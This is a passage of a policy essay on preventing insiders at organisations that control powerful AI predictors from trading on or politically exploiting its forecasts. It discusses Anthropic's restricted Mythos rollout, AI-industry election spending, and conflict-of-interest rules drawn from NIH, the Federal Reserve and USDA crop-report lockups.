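A private company has already had to decide who should get a powerful AI first. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave a group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems, and did not release the model to the public.

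Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

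Anthropic restricted access because the same model could help attackers. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a general release. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted defenders to use that time. Simon Willison, a developer who does not work for Anthropic, accepted this reasoning and wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

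The restriction also gave the chosen organisations an advantage. A bank on the list could repair its software months before a competitor that wasn't on it, and could tell customers so. A partner that found a serious flaw in another company's product could in principle have sold that company's shares before the news came out. But much of the benefit went to outsiders, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Glasswing is therefore closer to discovery in Hirshleifer's sense, which creates something of public value, than to secret foreknowledge of a harvest.

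Anthropic's choice of partners drew criticism. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, praised the company for warning others but objected that it had included no labour union or civil-society group. AFV's Italian blog post *Se l'accesso alla IA è una questione tra colossi privati* (2026) counted 14 recipients that it could name. All were based in the United States, and four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic.

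These four companies also run much of the world's software, so they would probably have been on the list without their investments. Anthropic later explained that it chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but it favours large companies, and outsiders cannot tell how strictly Anthropic applied it without knowing who asked for access and was refused. The custodian of a scientific predictor would face the same suspicion if it gave early medical forecasts to four drug companies that owned its shares.

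The US government also had a say in who got access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to adding those companies, citing security and a possible shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to use Mythos. The Financial Times reported that these included countries friendly to the United States, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

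### From private gain to power

Insiders might also gain power by getting rich. In the most worrying version, they spend their profits on computing power and better access to AI, then use their wealth to weaken the rules that constrain them. This lets them make more money and repeat the process.

Such a loop does not have to run out of control. Suppose each dollar of profit, after passing through every step, brings in another *g* dollars. If *g* is less than one, the total from the first dollar is

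$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

At *g* = 0.5, each pass through the loop adds less than the last, and the insider ends up with two dollars. The gains grow without limit only if *g* is at least one, which requires every step to work well.

Trading profits look too small to buy the computing power a rogue employee would need to build a rival predictor. The thousand trades a year in the earlier example would bring in $400 million, which is less than half the cost of the billion-dollar training run and less than 1% of the $42 billion in notes that Anthropic may use to pay rent for chips. Profits of that size might help a custodian pay its bills. But insiders already have access to the custodian's predictor, so they would probably find the money more useful in politics.

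If they start with a fund of $100 million and earn 8% a year, roughly what a good ordinary investment might earn, they will have 100 × 1.08¹⁰ = $216 million to spend after ten years. If a predictor raises the return to 30%, they will have 100 × 1.3¹⁰ = $1.38 billion, which would take 34 years to reach at 8%. The higher return is difficult to keep up as the fund grows. At a profit of $400,000 a trade, the fund needs 75 successful trades in the first year and almost 800 in the tenth, so the trading becomes harder to hide as the fund becomes large enough to matter politically.

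### What the money could buy

Elon Musk's spending on the US midterm elections of November 2026 gives some idea of what such sums can do. Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, gave about $216 million to America PAC, a group he founded to help Republican candidates. The fund earning 8% would hold the same amount. His contributions came to $445.6 million by mid-October, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (El Cronista, 2026) gives a wider count that includes state politics. The $1.38 billion fund could pay for about three campaigns of this size.

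Musk's spending did not get him the results he wanted. He spent about $212 million supporting Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, and Paxton lost by 12 percentage points. By the next morning, 44 of the 106 congressional candidates backed by Musk or his groups had lost, at least 19 had won, and the rest were in undecided races. The Democrats won both houses of Congress.

People in the AI industry also spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money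 for elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York State's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost, although NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him.

Leading the Future did better overall, with 41 of the 48 candidates it supported elected to Congress, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It also could not count on their loyalty. In Florida it spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

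The money may still have had an effect despite these results, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. A predictor might also help a donor spend more wisely. With one, Musk might have decided not to spend money in Texas. If 20 races looked close but the predictor showed that money could change the result in only four, a donor with $20 million could spend $5 million on each of those four instead of $1 million on all 20.

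Campaign spending seems to have strengthened the checks on the AI industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning by campaigning against technology billionaires, and some of the winners now plan to investigate the companies. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, which suggests that the groups had become wary of attracting attention.

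However, voters cannot punish influence they do not know about. If the custodian's head tells a minister about a failing drug, the tip involves no reportable donation or public advertisement that would alert them. Private forecasts could therefore weaken checks without provoking the backlash that open campaign spending can.

The last step, from weaker checks to more profit, is plausible but limited. If a custodian persuaded legislators to let it keep its query logs secret, its insiders could trade for longer without being caught. But markets have limited depth, so *g* would fall as the sums grew. For a loop that runs on trading profits and campaign donations, *g* is therefore probably well below one. A single political success could still give a custodian a lasting advantage without repeating the loop, for example if a government made it the only legal owner of a powerful predictor.

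### Rivals, short leads and governments

Competition is one reason to doubt that a custodian could become very powerful. Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within a year, which does not fit well with Forethought's prediction that the number of leading projects will shrink. Rivals with similar predictors would warn the public, or at least the prime minister's opponents, about the failing bank, but only if they thought to ask about it and had the necessary data. Competition also would not stop insiders at each company from trading secretly.

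The lead over public models may also be only about six months. Forethought replies that a few months could become an enormous lead once AI speeds up its own development, but that depends on AI doing the research. For a predictor, a better reply is that political opportunities are often brief. The prime minister needs to keep his forecast secret only until election day. He will then have several years in office, even if every newspaper has an equally good predictor a week later.

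Shallow markets are a stronger objection, because they limit how much money insiders can make by trading and so how much political influence they can buy, but they do not reduce the value of a favour, a well-timed announcement or a patent.

Finally, a government could take control. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, so the company turned both models off for everyone. The government said it feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards.

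About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and then lifted the restrictions on Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. He also thinks a hostile relationship with the government could have endangered Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

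A company that the government can shut down overnight is not close to escaping ordinary checks. But the government's control let officials choose who would get Mythos back first, and they included federal agencies, so access did not become more equal. If a government took over a scientific predictor, its officials would become the insiders, and they already have the police, the army and the power to make rules. Like the prime minister in the bank example, they would not need to make money from a forecast to benefit from it.

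Forethought therefore recommends sharing AI's strategic abilities with the public if that is safe. Otherwise, it recommends sharing them with many people inside the project, with its auditors, and with the legislature as well as the executive. The opposition in parliament would then learn about the bank on the same day as the prime minister, and could tell voters why he wanted an early election.

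## Conflict-of-interest rules for leaders and staff

Sharing a predictor's answers with auditors and legislators makes it harder for one leader to exploit those answers, but it also gives more people information they could trade on. To punish a trade, investigators have to find it and then show what the trader knew. A custodian can instead restrict in advance what its insiders may own, whom they may work for and which decisions they may take part in. An insider who owns a prohibited share then breaks the rules regardless of what they knew.

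### What each rule stops

Organisations with valuable secrets usually combine several of these rules:

| Rule | What it stops | How an insider gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: insiders report what they own | Secret stakes in companies that a decision affects | Leaving out a relative's account |
| Pre-clearance: an ethics officer must approve each trade | Trades that look suspicious beforehand | Giving an innocent reason for the trade |
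| Blackout period: nobody trades near important news | Last-minute trades | Trading earlier on a longer forecast |
| Divestment: insiders sell certain holdings | Favouring a company one owns | Moving the shares to a brother |
| Blind trust: a trustee invests without telling the owner | Favouring holdings and choosing trades | Remembering what went in, or dropping hints to the trustee |
| Recusal: a person stays out of a decision | Voting for one's own interest | Lobbying colleagues in private |
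| Information barrier: one team may not see another's work | Leaks from forecasters to a drug or trading team | Talking over lunch |
| Limits on outside work | Payments from companies that want early findings | Collecting the reward in a later job |
| Cooling-off period after departure | Taking fresh forecasts to a new employer | Waiting, if the forecast lasts longer than the ban |

Some of these rules, such as blackout periods on trading, work only when important news comes on a known date. A company can bar its staff from trading before quarterly results because the date is set in advance. A predictor can produce market-moving news whenever somebody asks it a good question, so its custodian's blackout period would have to be permanent.

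Recusal keeps a person out of a decision but doesn't stop her from using what she knows. Suppose a director owns shares in the drug company's rival and leaves the room while the board decides whether to publish the trial forecast. If she has already read the forecast, she can still buy more of the rival's shares that evening. To prevent this, she would have to step aside before the predictor produced the forecast. A blind trust has a similar weakness. If she puts in startup shares that nobody will buy, she can be fairly sure that the trust still holds them years later.

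### Restricted lists and index funds

Banks often keep a restricted list of companies they have confidential information about, and forbid staff to trade those companies' shares. The list is manageable because a bank knows who its clients are, but a predictor's forecasts can be relevant to any company. The trial forecast alone is relevant to the maker of the drug, its rival and perhaps the supplier of an ingredient for the better molecule. After a year of such questions, the list would include much of the stock market.

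A shorter list would leak information. If a small drug maker appeared on it, everybody at the custodian would know that there was an important prediction about it. Pre-clearance can also leak information. An employee could ask permission to buy shares in ten drug companies and be refused for one. She wouldn't know whether the news was good or bad, but her brother could buy options that pay off if that company's share price moves sharply in either direction.

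The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to forbid event contracts on subjects connected to the employer or to what staff learn in their roles. It also suggests requiring people in sensitive jobs to disclose their prediction-market accounts. At Google, such a ban would clearly cover bets on the company's search rankings. Staff at an organization that controls a powerful scientific AI could learn about almost anything in their roles, so a ban on all event contracts would be easier to follow and enforce there.

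The custodian could limit insiders' share ownership to broad index funds, which hold small stakes in hundreds or thousands of companies. The trial forecast implies that the drug company's shares are worth 27% less than their price. An insider who sells $1 million of borrowed shares can expect to make about $272,000, if her selling doesn't move the price. If the company makes up 0.1% of an index fund, the same forecast implies a loss of only $272 on a $1 million holding in the fund.

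Index funds give much less protection when a forecast concerns the whole market. An insider who knew the country's largest bank was about to fail could sell $1 million of an index fund before a 20% fall and avoid losing $200,000. The custodian would therefore also have to make insiders buy and sell on a schedule they set long in advance. Land, private companies and relatives' accounts would still need separate rules.

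### Consulting at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, resembles a public custodian in some ways. Its scientists may learn early whether a treatment works, and they help decide which treatments get tested. Until 1995 they could earn at most $25,000 a year from outside work, could spend at most 500 hours a year on it, and could not accept company stock as payment. Harold Varmus, then the director, removed all three limits.

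Eight years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Merger* (2003) documented hundreds of payments from drug and biotech companies to senior NIH officials. One deputy laboratory director received more than $1.4 million in fees over 11 years. The officials said their consulting had NIH's approval and had not affected their work.

NIH managed these conflicts through recusals, which it enforced by an honour system. The agency's top diabetes researcher took part in several decisions about a company that was paying him, despite signing a promise not to. The head of another institute signed a recusal covering the German company Schering AG, and his institute then tested a Schering drug on patients. He said he hadn't known who made the drug. Insiders with access to a scientific AI's predictions would often have the same difficulty, since someone who asks about a disease may not know which companies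 the answer will affect.

Disclosure had also stopped working, partly because of how NIH assigned pay grades. Of the 2,259 employees who earned more than the threshold for public reports, only 127 filed one. A 1998 legal opinion had based the filing requirement on the lowest salary in a pay grade instead of a person's actual salary, and NIH moved many well-paid scientists into grades that started below the threshold. NIH said the main purpose of these grades was to attract and keep the best scientists.

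The newspaper later counted at least 530 NIH scientists who had taken fees, stock or stock options from biomedical companies over five years, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. One of them, the psychiatric researcher Trey Sunderland, accepted about $612,000 from Pfizer without the required approval. He pleaded guilty to a federal conflict-of-interest charge and agreed to pay the government $300,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Penalized researcher retires*.

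In February 2005, NIH banned all its employees from working for drug companies, biotech firms, health insurers and the research institutions it funded. Staff who had to file financial disclosures could no longer own shares in drug or biotech companies, and other staff could own only limited amounts. The government received more than 1,400 comments on the rules, about 1,200 of them from NIH employees, and most of the general comments were critical.

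The final version, issued in August (NIH, 2005), kept the ban on consulting for industry but relaxed the other restrictions. Only senior employees, with their spouses and minor children, had to sell holdings above $15,000 in any one affected company. Staff could again give university lectures, review grants and work with scientific societies, often with prior approval. According to MDedge, about 200 people had to sell shares, about 6,000 had to disclose more, and about 12,000 had no new requirement to report stock.

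The February rules had also required approval for nearly all outside jobs, including mowing lawns and teaching the piano. HHS's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005) dropped this requirement for jobs unrelated to the agency, while acknowledging that the narrower rule would miss some violations.

The ban on consulting had a large effect. Researchers surveyed 900 NIH scientists in late 2008 and early 2009, and 70% replied. The share who consulted for industry had fallen from 33% to 8%, and the share on company scientific advisory boards from 32% to 16%. The scientists still published about 5.3 articles a year each, as many as before. These figures are self-reported, and some scientists may not have wanted to admit to consulting after the ban.

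The harm to recruitment is harder to measure. In an NIH survey (2006) answered by 48% of staff, 73% expected the rules to improve the agency's credibility with the public, but 56% thought they would hurt recruitment. Among tenured and tenure-track scientists, 91% expected them to hurt recruitment, and almost 39% said they were looking for another job, or had considered it, because of the rules. The Cancer Letter reported that the director of the National Cancer Institute also blamed the rules for problems with hiring and keeping staff, citing one scientist's departure as an example.

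However, NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results* states that resignations and retirements among its scientists had not changed in 2005. That is only one year, and the records could not include people who never applied. The unhappiest group also had the skills a custodian would find hardest to replace. A predictor's best scientists could easily find work at AI companies with looser rules, so the custodian might have to pay them more.

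The $15,000 limit mainly addresses bias, because an official with a small stake has little reason to favour a company. It also means that, with the trial forecast, she can avoid a loss of at most about $4,100 by selling early. But it doesn't prevent her from betting on a fall in price, which requires no holding. The Federal Reserve's rules address trading much more directly.

### Trading at the Federal Reserve

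Officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, know about interest-rate decisions before investors do. In September 2021 the presidents of its Dallas and Boston branches, Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, announced their resignations after reports about their trades in 2020. According to Fortune (2024), Kaplan said he had followed the rules, and the Fed's inspector general later criticised those rules for doing too little to support public confidence.

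The inspector general also investigated the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and its former vice chair, Richard Clarida, but Federal Reserve OIG (2024) found insufficient evidence to refer anyone for insider trading. When someone has both secret information and ordinary investments, it is very difficult to show why they made a particular trade.

The new rules mostly avoid that question. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading* (2022, reaffirmed January 2026), named for the committee that sets interest rates, covers top Fed officials, the staff who regularly advise them, and the spouses and minor children of both groups. They may not buy shares in individual companies or funds that concentrate on one industry. They also may not own individual bonds, cryptocurrencies or commodities as investments, trade derivatives, or bet on falling prices by selling borrowed shares.

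Fed officials must give 45 days' notice of any trade they are still allowed to make, and they cannot withdraw the notice. It must name a window of at most seven days for the trade. An ethics official must then approve the trade. Officials must keep most new investments for at least a year, and they may not place orders from the second Saturday before an interest-rate meeting until the day after it ends. The Fed can also bar them from trading when markets are under stress.

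These delays would be less effective against an insider who has the AI's predictions. If the drug trial will report in 60 days, an insider who already owns the company's shares can give notice today and sell them between days 45 and 52, before the failure is announced. The one-year holding period stops quick profits, but if good news permanently raises a share's price, the buyer can wait a year and keep most of the gain. The ban on buying individual shares therefore matters more than the delays, and a custodian would also have to make insiders sell the shares they already own.

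The Fed's policy has two limits that a custodian should not copy. It lets officials buy shares in small businesses, which makes sense for a central bank but would let an insider with early access to the AI's predictions invest in a startup whose molecule the AI favors. Its explicit ban on prediction-market bets covers only the committee's own actions, so it would not clearly stop a bet on a drug trial.

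Federal Reserve OIG (2023) pointed out that the first version of the Fed's policy also failed to cover some officials who could see the most confidential information. The Fed extended the rules to more staff in 2024 and began checking disclosures against transaction statements, according to ICBA (2024), a trade group for small banks.

The Fed's rules did not prevent every forbidden trade. Fortune (2025) reported that Fed governor Adriana Kugler disclosed more than a dozen trades in individual shares for 2024, including some during blackout periods. In July 2025 she asked for a waiver for her spouse's breaches, according to the Standard's *Former Fed Governor Kugler's exit came amid forbidden trading activity*. Fed chair Jerome Powell refused. She missed that month's meeting and announced her resignation the day after it.

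The trades by Kugler and her spouse broke the rules whether or not they used inside information, so nobody had to prove that they did. That made it possible to act, whereas the earlier investigation of Powell and Clarida had found too little evidence. But the Fed learned of the trades from the couple's disclosures, and someone who intended to cheat would probably not have reported them.

The case also shows that an official can lose her job over the rules, though not how many able people turn down a post because of them. The Fed has a near-monopoly on setting US interest rates, which makes its top jobs attractive to economists. A custodian would have that advantage in recruiting only while its predictor was clearly better than its rivals'.

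### Telling people about a conflict

Both agencies require disclosure to officials who can act on it. Boards often use a weaker form, in which a colleague with a conflict discloses it but still gives advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effects of this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent each volunteer a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate. The rest earned more if the guess was high, and only one of the two groups of volunteers they advised was told this.

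| The adviser's interest | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High guess, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led the guessers to discount the advice more heavily, but the advisers increased their exaggeration by even more, so the average guess was higher than when the conflict was secret. The experimenters suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that they expected the guessers to discount their advice.

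*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), by the same team, found support for both explanations. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reported six experiments that showed another problem. After an adviser disclosed a conflict, people trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation or deprive the adviser of income. The pressure was weaker if someone else disclosed the conflict or if people could decide in private.

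Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, especially when there is feedback or a threat of punishment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of these results because the experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In real organisations, most biased advisers sincerely believe what they say. Disclosure does have one clear benefit in the laboratory, where advisers who would have to reveal a conflict often avoid it if they can.

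A research director who owns shares in the rival drug maker might disclose them to the custodian's board and then recommend holding back the trial forecast. On this evidence, the board should get advice from somebody else rather than try to discount his, because it will probably discount too little. The experiments are a much weaker argument against reporting one's holdings to an ethics officer, who can order a sale and doesn't have to take the owner's advice.

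### What the law already requires

The minimum legal duty depends on what kind of organisation the custodian is. If it is part of the US government, a federal criminal statute (18 U.S.C. 208) forbids its officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their finances. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a prospective employer count as the official's own. A wilful violation can be punished by up to five years in prison.

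Section 208 would bar a health official who owned a large stake in the drug company from helping to decide whether to publish the forecast. If he took no part in any decision, he could read the forecast and sell his shares without violating the section, though other laws might forbid this. Regulations also exempt listed shares worth up to $15,000 in total, and the section does not apply to the president, who might have the most access.

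Company directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty. In Delaware, a company can recover profits they made by trading on its confidential information, even if the company lost nothing. This rule goes back to *Brophy v. Cities Service* (1949), in which an executive's secretary bought the company's shares because he knew it was about to buy them itself. But the claim belongs to the company, so it is worth little if all the directors have been trading and none wants to sue.

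A US charity may not let its earnings benefit insiders, and any benefit to other private parties must be incidental to its public purpose. A charity that breaks these rules can lose its tax exemption, which harms the public it serves as well as the people responsible. Congress therefore added a tax on the insiders. A person with substantial influence over the charity who receives more from it than she gives in return must repay the excess and pay a tax of 25% of that amount. If she doesn't repay the excess in time, she owes a further tax of 200% of it.

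Suppose a charity's chief executive makes $400,000 from the trial forecast with the board's permission, and the tax authority counts the whole profit as an excess benefit. She must repay the $400,000 with interest and owes a tax of $100,000, or $900,000 if she refuses to repay. Managers who knowingly approved the deal together owe 10% of the profit, up to $20,000. It is uncertain whether the authority would treat a trading profit this way, since the money came from other investors. The tax usually does not apply to ordinary employees, because they have too little influence. Private foundations face a stricter tax on self-dealing, which applies to most transactions with insiders even at a fair price.

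### Rules at AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to SmartAsset. The listing gave the company's employees, who numbered about 5,300 in September, a new way to profit from company secrets. The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reports that the company was considering requiring all employees to sell their stock through preset plans. Most companies use such plans only for top executives and some finance and legal staff.

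These plans take their name from the SEC's Rule 10b5-1. An employee decides in advance when or at what price to sell, and can then sell even if she later learns something important. Some executives used to adopt a plan just before bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (2025) cites an estimate that insiders who traded within 60 days of adopting a plan made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days, and trades soon after adoption have fallen sharply. Other employees have to wait only 30 days, so requiring everyone to use a plan would offer limited protection if staff could foresee events two months ahead.

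The plans also cover only Anthropic's own stock. An employee who learned from an AI that another company's drug would fail could follow her plan and still bet against that company. US disclosure rules likewise require a listed company to publish its insider-trading policy only for trades in its own securities. OpenAI has gone beyond share trading at least once, when it dismissed an employee over prediction-market bets, but the known suspicions there also concern events at the company itself.

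A company going public must disclose in its prospectus any transactions of more than $120,000 with its directors, executives and their close relatives. This rule would cover a contract to buy power from a director's company, but not a private hint about an enzyme.

thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If Anthropic came to control a powerful scientific AI, its founders and employees would have to obey strict rules on trading and outside investments. But they could also remove the trust, the independent body most likely to insist on those rules.

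### A rule set for the drug trial

A custodian could combine the stronger parts of these systems into four rules. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Who may query.** Only people on a registered project may question the predictor, each under their own name. Six medical researchers have a project on the disease and ask whether the trial will succeed. The system logs every question, including those from the chief executive.
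2. **Who sees the answer.** The six researchers see it, along with two people who prepare it for publication. The board, the custodian's drug-development team, its funders and its customers have to wait.
3. **Who may trade.** Anybody who can query the predictor or see unpublished answers may own only cash and broad index funds, and must buy and sell the funds on a schedule set a year ahead. Event contracts, options and stakes in private companies are forbidden. New insiders have six months to sell what they own, and get no access until they have done so. The rule covers spouses and dependent children and lasts for a year after the insider leaves.
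4. **Who approves.** An ethics officer without access to the predictor handles ordinary requests, so a refusal cannot reveal a forecast. Exceptions, and anything involving a leader, go to an outside committee that publishes its decisions. Brokers send statements directly to an outside auditor, who compares them with the query log.

If the custodian pays its staff in its own shares, the third rule needs an exception for them, with sales only through preset plans.

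The employee who sells borrowed shares in her own name breaks the third rule, even if nobody can prove why she sold. The director who wants to invest in a startup has to choose between that investment and access to the predictor. An outside director such as the chief executive of a drug company could stay on the board without selling his own company's shares, because the second rule keeps him from seeing unpublished forecasts.

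Tying the rules to access also keeps down their cost. After NIH narrowed its rule, only about 200 people had to sell shares. If 40 people at the custodian could see unpublished answers, paying each an extra $50,000 a year to accept the restrictions would cost $2 million a year, equal to the profit from five of the trades that earn $400,000 each. Some would still owe large taxes when they sold old investments, because private employees cannot postpone that tax as US officials who have to sell often can.

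The rules do much less to stop insiders from passing on forecasts in conversation. If one of the six researchers tells her brother about the trial, his trades never appear in the auditor's records, and if the custodian's head tips off a minister, there may be no trade at all. The custodian can make both tips less valuable by publishing the forecast quickly, because the brother and the minister benefit only while others don't know it.

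## Mandatory disclosure and simultaneous release

Simultaneous release means giving a market-moving output to everyone at the same moment. If the custodian published the drug trial forecast as soon as the predictor produced it, there would be no lead time, and nobody would have to trust the six researchers to keep quiet. The US Department of Agriculture has tried to release its crop forecasts to everyone at once for more than a century, and it created its procedure after a leak.

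### The cotton leak of 1905

The department published an estimate of the coming cotton harvest six times a year, around the third day of the month, using information from thousands of correspondents and local agents. The estimate strongly affected the price of cotton. The department's Bureau of Statistics tabulated up to six sources separately and combined them only shortly before release, according to the National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), which does this work today. AgriNews' *Indiana farmer guest of USDA report lockup* (2024) adds that three people, led by the bureau's chief, then reviewed the results. Few people could therefore know the final figure before release, and only for a short time.

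Prosecutors accused Edwin Holmes, an associate statistician at the bureau, of giving the figures to cotton speculators in advance. In the department's account, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), an official signalled to a trader by raising and lowering a window blind. The Supreme Court's summary of the charges describes bribery and a falsified report but does not mention the blind. According to the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Southern New York (1908), Holmes was to receive a percentage of the speculators' gains, whether they came from private information or from "the public's misinformation". An insider at a predictor's custodian could likewise alter an answer before its release, so a release procedure has to protect the content as well as the timing.

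Moses Haas, one of the speculators, fought an order sending him from New York to Washington for trial, arguing in part that no statute prohibited leaking official secrets before publication. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Haas v. Henkel* (1910), holding that a conspiracy can defraud the United States without costing it any money, if its purpose is "impairing, obstructing, or defeating the lawful function of any department of government". The Court counted publishing fair reports at a set time as such a function.

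The decision settled where Haas would stand trial, not whether he was guilty. Justice David Brewer agreed with the result but doubted that the indictments were valid. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Court discussed Haas's case and explained that a conspiracy to defraud the United States requires dishonest means. Prosecutors can still bring this charge, and they don't have to prove that a government forecast is property, a question that has caused much trouble in wire fraud cases. But a conspiracy requires at least two people, so an official who trades alone can't be charged with it.

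Congress had meanwhile passed a statute on crop information in March 1909. Its present version, section 1902 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to anyone working for the US government whose position gives them information that could affect the price of an American crop, if the law or their agency's rules require them to withhold it until a fixed time. They commit a crime if they wilfully pass the information to someone not entitled to it, or if they buy or sell any quantity of the crop before the information is public. They must have actually known the rule they broke, and the maximum sentence is ten years. A companion section from the same act, *18 U.S.C. § 2072*, makes it a crime to knowingly issue a false crop report, with a maximum sentence of five years.

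Prosecutors do not have to show that the official deceived anybody, so a superior's approval of the trade would not be a defence, whereas the source's consent can be one under the misappropriation theory. But the statute covers only people acting for the US government and trades in the crops themselves, so an official who learned of a poor harvest could buy shares in a fertiliser company without breaking it. A version for a scientific predictor would have to cover private custodians and anything an insider could trade. It would also need a fixed release time to define when trading is forbidden.

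### Inside the sealed room

The U.S. Department of Agriculture relies mostly on preventing leaks. Statisticians at its National Agricultural Statistics Service finish the most sensitive reports in what the department calls lockup.

1. Field offices send their estimates to headquarters in encrypted form. The estimates stay encrypted until the lockup area is secure.
2. An officer stands at the only entrance. Staff lock and alarm the doors, cover the windows with shades that have tamper-resistant seals, and switch off all telephone and internet connections.
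3. Authorised people leave their phones outside and sign an agreement saying that they have done so. Equipment monitors the area for wireless signals.
4. The statisticians decrypt the data and prepare the report. Nobody may leave before the release. In an extreme emergency, according to NASS's *Security Pledge*, an employee may go out only with an armed guard, who stays with them until the report is public.
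5. Staff reconnect the lines and publish the report to everyone.

Farm Journal (2007) described the last part of one such morning. The Secretary of Agriculture entered at 8:00, signed the report and heard a briefing on it. At 8:29 an employee opened a locked cabinet and restored the connections, and at 8:30 the report went out. The department's political head therefore had the report for half an hour, but in a sealed area where he could not pass it to anyone outside.

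The department says there has been no breach since 1905, although it would not necessarily know about a successful leak. According to its own history, a group of consumer activists who studied federal agencies in 1969 thought the department kept secrets better than any other organisation they had looked at.

Until August 2018, the department let reporters work inside the lockup so that they could have stories ready at the release time. DTN's *USDA Ends Report Access for Media* (2018) reports that farm groups had complained about heavy trading in the seconds after each release. Although the release was legally simultaneous, news agencies could send figures directly from such rooms to high-speed traders, who could act on them while most people were still waiting for a government website to load.

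### Prices that move before the news

If traders often learn official figures early, prices should start moving before the release in the direction the news will push them. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, tested this on 30 regular economic announcements, such as retail sales and new unemployment claims, using second-by-second prices of US stock and government-bond futures from January 2008 to March 2014. They measured the surprise in each release as the difference between the published figure and professional economists' median forecast.

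Twenty of the announcements moved the markets. For nine of those, prices began drifting in the correct direction about 30 minutes before the official release. On average, about 40% of the total price change happened before the release. Kurov and colleagues estimated that traders on the right side of these moves made about $184 million in a little over six years, or roughly $29 million a year.

The drift was larger where the release procedure was looser. Government agencies have to follow federal security guidelines for their main economic figures, but private organisations do not. Prices drifted before five of the seven private announcements, compared with four of the 13 official ones. Some organisations emailed or transmitted their figures to journalists and asked them to keep quiet until the release. For a private announcement with a typical-sized surprise, stock futures moved early by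 about 0.066% with this procedure and 0.032% without it. Thomson Reuters sold a two-second head start on one index of consumer confidence until 2013, when New York's attorney general investigated.

Sealed rooms also failed at times. At the Department of Labor, media companies installed their own equipment, which officials could not check, and one person took his phone out of its container and used it. One supposed news outlet was sending data to financial firms over fast connections. The department closed its press lockup in 2020.

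However, looser security doesn't explain all of the drift. Some of the clearest early movements came before the release of two surveys of purchasing managers, one for manufacturing and one for services, although nobody outside the organisation that runs them received the figures in advance. Traders may have forecast those results from their own data. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016), a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that careful analysis of public information can give traders an advantage without any leak.

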